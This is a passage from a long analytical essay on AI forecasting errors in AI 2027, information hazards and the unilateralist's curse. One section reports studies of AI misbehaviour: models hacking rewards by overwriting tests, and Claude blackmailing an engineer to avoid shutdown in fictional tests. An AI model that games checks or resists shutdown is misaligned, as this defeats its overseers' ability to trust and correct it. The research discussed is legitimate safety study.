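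Part of that shift came before titotal published. In May 2025, prompted by Johnson, Lifland had moved the median to February 2029. The largest single change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. He put the new version on the website without announcing it, and later apologised for that. The updated models still gave a chance of roughly 25 to 40% that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027.

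The AI Futures Project replaced the whole model in December. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. They have kept revising it, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and better evidence.

The Guardian covered the December revision under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that this article and others from The Independent and Inc. contain substantial errors. To prevent further confusion, it separates the output of each model from the authors' overall forecasts, and the median of many simulations from the result of a single run with median inputs. These distinctions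 are real, but they are hard to convey in a news story that has room for only one date.

### Why an accurate forecast may prove little

In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. By its own assessment, measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, and few of the group's critics had written down predictions that others could grade. But the grading hardly tests the part of the model that titotal attacked.

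The steady curve and the accelerating one are close at first. Both start from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Without any help from AI itself, the steady curve gives a horizon of 95 minutes after one year and the accelerating curve gives 115 minutes, a difference that could easily fall within the uncertainty of METR's measurements. After three years, the steady curve gives 64 hours and the accelerating curve gives about five years of work. A forecaster could therefore be right about the first year using either curve and still have no evidence about the third.

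Errors can also cancel. The bug made the forecast for superhuman coders about nine months too early. If another mistake had delayed it by nine months, the model would have given the right date despite having two faults. A sound model can also miss, since an event should fall outside a well-judged 80% range one time in five.

Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same progress on benchmarks and still have very different timelines, because some of them think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. It mentions this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, and grading 2025 forecasts can't show which of them is right.

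The argument about the model's structure has therefore continued alongside the grading. In August 2026, AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with Lifland, still covered why superhuman AI would arrive in 2027 and when time horizons become infinite.

### Would a journal have caught the errors?

The economist Tyler Cowen had long argued that claims about AI doom need traditional peer review and formal modelling. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he presented titotal's critique as a vindication. But Lifland and Jurkovic had attempted formal modelling, so the episode supports at most his call for peer review. His headline also spreads the damage by blaming a whole community for mistakes in one group's forecast.

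A blogger who accepted many of titotal's points thought Cowen had it backwards. He argued that a knowledgeable stranger had read the work closely and the authors had corrected it, which is all peer review is supposed to do. A commenter replied that the timing matters, because an independent editor would have made the authors satisfy anonymous reviewers before anyone else read the forecast. Few of the people who saw AI 2027 could check its methods, and few would ever see the critique. Many would notice pages of serious-looking analysis and assume somebody had checked it.

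The commenter is right about the timing, but it is less clear that referees would have found the same errors. Referees could have spotted the infinite horizon without opening the code, because it follows from one sentence in the write-up. To find the bug, they would have had to run the simulation or read its code line by line, which referees often don't do. titotal did it in his spare time and produced a dozen graphs of his own. The biomedical studies discussed earlier can't show how often referees catch errors like these.

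Review also takes months, and a forecast about 2027 loses value quickly. An editor might have rejected the paper as too speculative, and the authors would probably then have published it themselves. They could have had some of the benefits of review without a journal, for instance by offering the bounty before publication.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field

Researchers were criticising this field's methods before AI 2027. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at Oxford and Cambridge, argued that the study of existential risk was not yet fit for purpose. They thought its most influential approach relied on vague definitions and arbitrary categories of risk, and ignored much of what other fields had learned about assessing risk. They also objected that it mixed the question of how humanity might die out with the question of what kind of future would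 be best. They wanted the field to borrow better methods, recruit people with more varied views and give the public more say in its policy recommendations.

Checking the arithmetic may not be enough, because reviewers who share an author's assumptions may correct the numbers without questioning the assumptions. A referee from Lifland's field might have asked him for a better doubling time, while one from another discipline might have asked why he measured progress in doublings.

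Some of Cremer and Kemp's recommendations are hard to apply. Insurers can estimate flood risk from past floods, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to use as data. Cremer and Kemp could answer that other fields have methods for dealing with deep uncertainty, and that missing data calls for more careful methods. Giving the public more say might also make decisions fairer without making a growth curve more accurate.

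Their other charge concerned money. In a forum post about the paper, Cremer wrote that several senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Some had told her and Kemp privately that anyone who criticised central figures might lose access to grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified, but they thought a field could not be free or fair if people in it had that fear.

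By Cremer's own account, other readers had accused the paper of lacking rigour, so some of the resistance may have come from people who thought it was bad. An outsider can't easily separate that motive from fear of losing a grant, since a scholar with that fear can also find real faults in a draft. Defenders of the field can point out that it sometimes pays its critics. In 2022 the EA Forum held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism, and AI 2027 rewarded its critic titotal.

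But prizes may not reassure a researcher whose salary depends on one or two funders. The physicist titotal wrote under a pseudonym in his spare time, so he had little to lose. This is only one case, but it fits Cremer and Kemp's concern that the people best placed to criticise a model may have the most reason to keep quiet.

### Did publication cause the harm or expose the errors?

AI 2027 had already been through extensive private review. Hundreds of people read drafts, according to its authors, and one person involved called it the most intensive feedback he had seen on a big writing project. But nearly all of the feedback was on the scenario. Lifland estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort. He had sent the model's write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but thought almost none of them had looked at it. He had mainly asked FutureSearch's forecasters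 for numbers, not comments on the model's structure. Nobody raised titotal's objections during this review.

Keeping the model private would therefore probably have preserved its errors. The date would still have been in the story, because it came from Kokotajlo's earlier median, and he said the team had used the timelines model mostly as a sanity check. Many readers were surprised to learn this. The person who had praised the private feedback wondered whether publishing the scenario without any supplements would have been better. That would have spared the authors some embarrassment, but readers would have had even less idea where the date came from.

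The harm came mostly from the publicity. A million people read a vivid story with a year in its title, and many took the supplements as proof that the year had been calculated. But the publicity also led titotal, who had planned to ignore the forecast, to critique it. A model posted quietly on a forum might have misled fewer people, but it might also have attracted nobody willing to read 300 lines of code.

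The authors could have released the model and the code, with the bounty, a few months before the story. Perhaps nobody would have taken up the bounty, but Johnson made suggestions within weeks of publication, and those alone moved one median by 18 months.

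## When is a strategic model dangerous to share?

The timelines model behind AI 2027 misled readers because parts of it were wrong, but an accurate model can also do harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help somebody cause it. His paper catalogues such risks without estimating how common or serious they are, and he thinks the best response in many cases is to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist.

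False information falls outside this definition, but a rough model can be both misleading and dangerous. The $10 million model may be badly wrong about the probability of risk B but right that the programme against B trains people in techniques that could cause B. Correcting the probability would not make the model safer to publish.

### How true information can do harm

The most obvious kind of hazard is a data hazard, in which specific details create the risk. For example, a burglar can rob a family more easily if he knows where they keep their money and when they will be home. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create the risk, because a capable person can work out the details. The first atomic explosions, for example, showed every government that an effort to build such a bomb could succeed. Soares worried about an idea hazard when he wondered whether MIRI's mathematics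 might be as useful for building AI as probability theory is.

Information that is already public can still pose an attention hazard, because drawing attention to it can cause harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples in which a public sign of concern, without any technical instructions, was enough to prompt a weapons programme. When countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that the Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme.

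Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom considers the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

A signalling hazard comes from what a text reveals about its author. Some subjects attract crackpots, so a serious academic who works on them may look like one. The most capable researchers may then avoid the subject, or study it with excessive formalism and expensive equipment that crackpots can't easily imitate. A researcher who fears looking like a crank also has a reason to turn a strategic model based on three guesses into a simulation, and readers may then trust the guesses more than they should. Lifland had a similar worry when he hesitated to add a warning to his forecast.

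### What a hostile reader could learn

The generality of strategy research reassured Rozendal and colleagues. It protects against data hazards, but much less against idea and attention hazards, which don't depend on detail. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the most effective ones. Ranking vulnerabilities is a large part of strategy research, and the better defenders are at identifying their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

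An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that only one of 200 conceivable attacks would work, and nobody knows which. A hostile group has time to try ten of them, and the defenders can guard against ten. If both sides choose at random, the chance that the group tries the working attack and the defenders haven't guarded against it is:

10/200 × 190/200 = 4.75%

Now a researcher publishes a list of the 20 most worrying attacks, and the working one is on it. Both sides choose their ten from the list, and the chance becomes:

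10/20 × 10/20 = 25%

The list has made attackers and defenders each ten times as likely to pick the working attack, but a successful attack is now about five times as likely. Publication would reduce the danger only if the defenders could guard against at least 19 of the 20 attacks.

If the researcher gives the list only to the defenders, the chance falls to 2.5%. But if the list has more than a 10% chance of leaking, the researcher would do better to keep it from everyone.

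This calculation assumes that the hostile group couldn't have drawn up the list itself. Lewis and colleagues think the danger of sharing depends a great deal on who the likely attackers are. If they are a few highly sophisticated organisations, they probably know the obvious possibilities already or will soon find them, so publishing those possibilities mostly helps the defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy insight can be dangerous, because plenty of them would never have reached it on their own.

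A model can also reveal its authors' plans to an opponent who doesn't want to cause a catastrophe. If a group campaigning for a safety law writes that success depends on three undecided legislators, a company that opposes the law learns whom to lobby.

Information can weaken a country's position by removing uncertainty. Bostrom discusses threats that work by raising the chance of a war that neither side wants, for instance by starting a small conventional conflict that might escalate. Such a threat depends on nobody knowing how leaders would behave in the crisis, so publishing a convincing model of their behaviour might make it useless. Bostrom suggests that the superpowers may have kept their strategies somewhat ambiguous during the Cold War for such reasons.

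Decision-makers can also misuse a true but incomplete model. A minister who hears that risk A is five times as likely as risk B, but not that B is much cheaper to reduce, may spend the whole budget on A. Bostrom notes that when the danger lies in partial information, the best response may be to provide more information. In this case, publishing the full model would be safer than publishing only its most striking number. A vivid description can also provoke reactions that a dry account of the same events would not. AI 2027's month-by-month story probably affected people who would have been unmoved by its supplements.

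### The dispute under the Convergence post

Commenters on Rozendal and colleagues' 2019 proposal argued about these risks. One sceptic thought strategy research could increase risks mainly through attention hazards, and was confused that anyone wanted more of it done in public. He declined to go into details because he didn't think such a discussion belonged in a public thread.

Defenders of the proposal agreed that serious information hazards existed, but thought people could still discuss everything else in public. One argued that if it was all right to discuss Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans, then there was room for public discussion of strategy. Another asked whether the critics really believed that Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* or the paper on the unilateralist's curse had done more harm than good. The unilateralist's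 curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several people can do it alone.

A critic replied that these were examples of publishing results rather than doing research in public. He knew of no public discussion that had led to Drexler's report. He thought a good research process would inevitably run into information hazards if it took place in public, but a private one could produce results that were safe to publish.

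This reply is a serious problem for the proposal, because publishing a rough model means doing some of the thinking in public. A book's author can remove a dangerous passage before anyone outside a small circle reads it, but someone who publishes a rough model invites strangers to extend it, and one of them may supply the dangerous passage in a comment. The Convergence side answered with a separate place for hazardous material (a network for sharing drafts) and a clear policy, which they admitted could be "improved on a lot". They also said that Convergence was prioritizing research on handling information hazards.

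*Superintelligence* is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the absence of an obvious disaster doesn't show that the book did more good than harm. It may have encouraged some readers to build AI by persuading them that AI could become extremely powerful. But the sceptic's position is hard to test, because anyone who believes that the best examples of hazardous strategy research are too dangerous to mention can't offer them as evidence. Readers have to decide how far to trust that person's judgement.

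Another commenter argued that even a general strategy implies technical details. A strategy that stresses caution about biosecurity, for instance, suggests that its authors consider biology riskier than other sciences. The commenter's example was the Space Shuttle. The American government said that the Shuttle would save money, but its figures clearly didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were rational and inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use. They built a copy to be ready when the Americans revealed it. The commenter thought that if there had been a secret use, the Soviets could probably have found it by asking what the Americans knew that the Soviets didn't.

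In this story, however, the Soviets drew their conclusion from an enormous public programme, so hiding a strategy paper would not have stopped them. A foundation that keeps its model private but announces its grants has the same problem, because anyone can see that $7 million went to B and wonder why. The Soviets also guessed wrong about why the Shuttle existed, and a frank and believable American explanation might have saved them the cost of building a copy.

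### How biologists decide what to publish

Biologists have faced these decisions with actual papers. Much biological information can help both doctors and attackers. Lewis and colleagues argue that the right amount of disclosure depends on both the information and who would use it. They reject the usual picture of a single scale from openness to secrecy and recommend thinking about the problem in three stages.

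Researchers should ask whether a project is likely to produce something dangerous before they start it, because once the paper is finished, only bad options remain. In 2011 a virologist presented controversial bird flu research at a conference in Malta, and an American advisory board later recommended that journals not publish his paper or a similar one. Governments, the World Health Organization and professional societies became involved, and the argument was never really settled. Lewis and colleagues warn that public disputes like this advertise the information, show attackers which approaches experts fear most, and reward scientists who want notoriety.

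The researchers should then work out how much the information would help good and bad actors, compared with what is already widely available. A dangerous project usually needs several pieces of knowledge. A piece adds most to the danger when it is the hardest to find and the others are already known. An obstacle that protects people today, such as the cost of a technique, may also disappear within a few years. When it is unclear how dangerous the information is, Lewis and colleagues usually favour caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the danger is therefore very valuable.

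If researchers decide to disclose something, they should choose the way that helps defenders most relative to attackers. They might check who has access, avoid highlighting possible misuse, or use jargon that professionals understand easily but others don't. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write on the EA Forum that mentioning an idea to one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of sharing it while avoiding most of the risk.

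The head of the programme against B most needs to know that it trains people in dangerous techniques, because the head can change the training. The foundation's director could tell them privately and publish the rest of the model without the remark. But donors would then miss the most important argument, and might fund the programme before the training had changed. Jargon would make the model harder for a hostile reader to follow, but also harder for donors and newcomers.

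Researchers can discuss a danger privately before making it public, as they did with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror life, published a short article in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. They estimated that nobody would be able to make such bacteria for at least a decade. They said that nobody should create them, and that funders should refuse to pay for the attempt, unless compelling new evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

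A request like this has to be public to work, because laboratories and funders need to know why they should avoid a project. The long lead time also made publicity safer than it would have been for an attack that could happen the next day. The technical report gave experts outside the private discussions something to check. But the publicity still drew attention to a frightening possibility, and nobody yet knows whether it has discouraged more people than it has interested.

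People who write rough models could follow these steps in the same order, but few could do as much work. A dangerous idea gets as much attention in a two-page post as in a long report, but the post lacks the evidence experts need to judge how real the danger is.

### The case against secrecy

Secrecy can slow down people trying to help. In 2013, scientists identified what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. They asked to publish their papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was available. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also severely limited how many research groups could develop one.

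The toxin turned out to be less alarming than it had seemed. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their findings contradicted both main claims, that the toxin was substantially different from known types and that existing antitoxins didn't work against it. Withholding the sequence had made these errors harder to discover. Something similar could easily happen with a strategic model. If an author keeps quiet about a supposed route to catastrophe, nobody can point out that it wouldn't work, and the author may divert money from real risks for years.

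Secrecy can also serve the interests of the people who impose it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings higher status and is many insiders' main source of power. These insiders will naturally see publication as dangerous. Kantrowitz thought that in peacetime a country would be better off with openness even if it cared only about military strength. Bostrom also observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay hidden.

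Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, raised a similar suspicion about AI forecasting in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that predictions of imminent AI attract money and attention, which gives people a reason to make them whether or not they are true. Secrecy makes such predictions harder to check, which protects the reputation of anyone who turns out to be wrong.

These motives are a reason to distrust a field's own estimate of how much it needs to hide, much as Bostrom expects scholars to overestimate how much their own field deserves support. They don't show that any particular secret is harmless, since a scientist may enjoy the status that comes with secret knowledge and still be right that the knowledge is dangerous.

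Bostrom also suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile, and people may damage them by making convenient exceptions. If researchers often cite hazards when critics ask for their reasoning, readers will learn to treat this as an excuse and may ignore a real warning. He presents both this case and the case for restricting some research, but doesn't choose between them.

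### Can writing about AI misbehaviour encourage it?

Publishing a strategic model about AI may be dangerous even if no hostile person reads it. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including discussions of how AI might deceive people or resist being shut down. A language model trained on many such discussions might learn that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same.

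At the start of 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an early test of this idea, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. An AI system hacks rewards when it gets a high score by violating the intention behind a task, for instance by overwriting the test that checks its code. The researchers used a language model to write two sets of documents, one describing a world in which Anthropic's AI system Claude often hacks rewards and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. The researchers then trained models of several sizes on each set and gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating.

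In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses after training on the first set, and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. One smaller model showed no increase after the first set, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The most blatant cheating remained very rare. In another model, attempts to overwrite the tests rose from 0.02% to 0.09%. More realistic safety training then reduced these attempts to about zero, though milder cheating remained slightly elevated.

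A forum author could hardly have this much influence. The first set contained 150 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Most of the effect appeared within the first 59 million, or roughly 44 million words. That would take about 8,800 forum posts of 5,000 words each, all making the same claim. Hu and colleagues call the large volume of text a key limitation and ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

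The EA Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* used this result to advise people who write threat models (descriptions of how an AI system could do harm). It recommends keeping most discussion of threat models public, because researchers outside the main organisations need it and because companies can train against threats they know about. It makes an exception for threats that nobody has discussed publicly, that are very hard to notice without special knowledge, or that would be especially horrific. The advice is sensible enough, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Reward hacking was already a familiar subject, so the results provide little evidence about a new threat described in a single post.

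In a larger experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. One version had ordinary internet text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents showing AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

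They then tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with a safe choice and a harmful but tempting one. Claude wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. One of them, based on a passage in AI 2027, asks the model whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. For some scenarios, Tice and colleagues had added thousands of documents about similar situations to the training text. They held back the others to see whether the effects would carry over. The models made the harmful choice this often:

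| Training text | Scenarios matched by added documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had a surprisingly small effect. Each matched scenario had about 2,800 of them, yet harmful choices rose by only six percentage points, and they didn't rise at all on the held-back scenarios. After the usual later stages of training, the model that had read these documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has already encountered it. However, when they added the documents only near the end of the initial training, some of the increase lasted.

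Removing discussion of AI made a bigger difference, but the filter flagged more than 9% of the training text, including general discussion of AI and science fiction about evil machines. The result therefore doesn't show whether safety researchers' writing was to blame, or how much forum posts contributed. The models were also far less capable than leading systems, and each scenario offered only two options. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

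Their results on good behaviour suggest that authors have a better option than silence. Many of the helpful documents described an AI system considering the harmful action and then rejecting it. An author who writes about a possible failure could also describe what a well-behaved system would do. It is unknown whether a few such paragraphs would have any effect, but they might still be useful to human readers.

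Anthropic has since blamed its models' behaviour partly on text they were trained on. In fictional test scenarios, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. They think that when Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on expectations about AI "most likely" learned from science fiction. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post on X, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That description is broad enough to include forum posts about AI risk.

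Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This shows that such texts can help, but not that stories about bad AI caused the problem, since the training could have worked even if something else was the cause. Another result gives that explanation some support. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in the test had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was drawing on general ideas about AI instead of its own training. But this result can't separate the influence of novels from that of research.

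The effects of training on documents may also be easy to undo. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional trading business in which an AI system either follows a charter or maximises profit. They then gave the models 8,192 practice examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers changed 164 of the practice examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often.

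Baines and colleagues didn't study writing about AI misbehaviour, and their setting was deliberately artificial. If their result carries over, a company's later training matters far more than anything an author of strategic models writes, and the company can't rely on encouraging stories to make up for mistakes in that training.

An author who is still worried could try to keep a post out of the training data without hiding it from other researchers. A reader of the EA Forum post offered to look into making some posts visible only to logged-in users. This might stop web scrapers, but it would probably also hide the posts from search engines, and so from newcomers like those who found Felicifia through Google.

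## Who should decide when researchers disagree about the danger?

Suppose five researchers read the $10 million model, and each notices that the programme against B trains people in techniques that could cause B. Four think pointing this out in public would help attackers more than donors, so they keep quiet. The fifth disagrees and mentions it in a forum post, which decides the matter for all five because the others can't take it back.

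When several researchers can each publish a dangerous idea, it gets out if even one of them underestimates the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and shows that it can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In 1979 the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret, but the magazine's decision alone was enough to make it public. The staff believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

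### How often somebody gets it wrong

In the paper's model, publishing has a true value that nobody knows, positive if it does good and negative if it does harm. Each researcher estimates this value with random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the true value.

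Let the true value be −1, so that publishing is a mistake. A researcher publishes only after overestimating the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If n researchers decide independently:

chance that somebody publishes = 1 − 0.841ⁿ

With five researchers the chance is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. It rises even though the researchers are just as careful and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high, because one person's excessive caution can't cancel out another's excessive optimism. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

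The chance that someone publishes harmful information depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of researchers' errors. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of five researchers publishes falls to 11%, but if their errors also double, it returns to 58%. Nobody has much data on extinction, so researchers may make their largest errors about the most harmful information.

Letting any of the five block publication creates the opposite problem. If the true value is +1, at least one overcautious researcher will still block the useful work 58% of the time, the same rate as before. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They compare it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution, and to the Norse god Baldr, who had to stay in the underworld because one giantess refused to weep for him.

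Five researchers who follow different rules would make mistakes this often:

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful text (−1) | Chance of blocking a useful text (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Publish if the average estimate is positive | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Averaging researchers' estimates of how good or bad publication would be does slightly better than voting, because a vote records only yes or no.

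Voting and averaging work this well only if the researchers' errors are independent, but people in a small field read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five publishes the harmful text falls to 41%, but averaging fails 10% of the time instead of 1%. If all five make exactly the same error, every rule in the table fails 16% of the time.

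A shared bias is worse. Suppose all five researchers overrate publication by 1, perhaps because their field rewards openness. Each would then publish the harmful text half the time, and the chance that at least one does rises to 97%. Voting or averaging their estimates would also lead to publication half the time. Adding more people with the same bias doesn't help, so the group needs someone who doesn't share it.

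The model also assumes that researchers give honest estimates. Someone determined to publish could claim an estimate of +10 and pull the average above zero, even if the other four all said −1. In a majority vote that person would have only one vote, so voting may be the better rule despite being slightly less accurate.

All five estimates are also equally reliable in the model, which is often unrealistic. If only one researcher knows that the programme against B has already changed its training, the other four may outvote that researcher. All five should share what they know before voting, if they can do so safely.

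### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone, or each block the others, should become just enough less willing to do so to remove the group's bias. They could do this by pooling their judgements, adjusting their own thresholds or deferring to the group.

Researchers may come to agree if they share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but people often still disagree after hearing the arguments. They also may not know who else has had the same idea. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He rightly assumed that other scientists were making similar discoveries, but he could hardly have asked them without revealing his own. At first he resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues,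 which started the British atomic bomb project.

A researcher who can't consult anyone can still require a higher estimate of a text's value before publishing it. Publishing only makes a difference if nobody else would do it, and in that case the others have probably judged it harmful. The researcher should ask how valuable publication is likely to be if everyone else's estimate is lower. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true values of possible publications follow the same bell curve as the errors. With two researchers, each should publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. For four researchers, this cuts the chance of publishing the harmful text from about 50% to 9%, and they still have a 94% chance of publishing a text worth +1. But each researcher needs some idea of how many others could publish and how large their errors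 are. Bostrom and colleagues think people usually can't apply this method in practice.

A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, explores what fully rational researchers would do. In its simpler model, a paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher has an impression of it. Suppose these impressions are right 75% of the time, and five researchers each publish only if their own impression is good. One of them has a good impression and considers the case in which nobody else publishes. The other four must then have bad impressions. The chance that the paper is good is therefore only 1 in 28, so she should not publish.

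But if all five reason this way, they all stay silent whatever their impressions. Their silence is then no evidence about the paper, so she might as well trust her own impression and publish. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing only some of the time, at random, when their impression is good. With 15 researchers, the right probability is about 15%. A harmful paper then still appears 43% of the time and a useful one stays hidden 18% of the time. This is much better than if they all followed their impressions, which would release the harmful paper 99% of the time. However, a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

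The post's author accepts the original paper's result but thinks people may behave more rationally than it assumes, since one study found that firms in federal auctions allow for the winner's curse. But firms that bid regularly can learn from their losses. A researcher may have to decide whether to publish a risky model only once, and may never find out whether the decision was right.

Researchers can also defer to the group about what to do without changing their minds, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism about publishing, but that one person's judgement would still be wrong 16% of the time in the example.

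Bostrom and colleagues prefer deferring to existing institutions or holding a majority vote. After two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. American microbiologists created their own procedure in 1974 by agreeing to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing the work.

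If nobody can organise a vote, each researcher can imagine one and publish only if they think a majority would approve. This works less well if researchers overestimate how many people agree with them, but it still restrains those who know they are unusually optimistic.

Any vote also requires deciding who can vote. A vote among people able to publish is biased towards publication, because it leaves out anyone who considered the subject too dangerous to study and so never learned enough to publish. Including everyone who would be affected may seem fairer, but Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that outsiders can't judge a dangerous discovery without learning what it is. They suggest that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew, though experts who already disagree about the danger may well disagree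 about how outsiders would vote.

### Would conformity have silenced Galileo?

The 2013 version says that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The 2016 version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Many people are now glad that both men acted alone.

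Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Scholars may also once have deferred to authority so much that the unilateralist's curse was a useful correction. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may no longer need that correction.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that unilateral action is still necessary because people feel loyal to their friends and dissenters risk losing funding and promotion. A general principle of conformity would add to this pressure, so anyone who wants to stop a publication should have to argue that it would cause a specific harm. This is a reasonable demand in a field where, according to Cremer and Kemp, some scholars feared losing grants if they criticised its central figures. But critics can't always describe the harm without causing it. The post also claims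 that well-meaning people acting alone contribute little to dangers such as the spread of weapons technology, because those dangers are widely understood. However, the staff of *The Progressive* understood the danger of publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design and published it anyway.

One commenter replied that the model doesn't apply to Galileo, because he and the Church didn't share a view of the common good. Others argued that past successes are a poor guide now that technology can have irreversible global effects. Another commenter worried that pressure to conform would destroy the independent opinions that make a vote useful. If 90% of a population takes its view from one guru, the majority adds nothing to the guru's opinion. This commenter recommended forming opinions independently but consulting many views before taking important actions.

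Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often solve the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, because later stages of drug development exist to detect such problems. The curse matters most where society has no such safeguards, as with new technologies, weakly regulated activities and very unlikely disasters. Armstrong adds that people have to rely on models to predict rare disasters, so their estimates will vary widely and the curse will be stronger.

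An informal model of an existential risk often has all these features. If the model recommends a grant, a foundation may still check it before paying. But if the danger lies in the information itself, publication is the last step, so no later check can help.

### Asking someone more experienced

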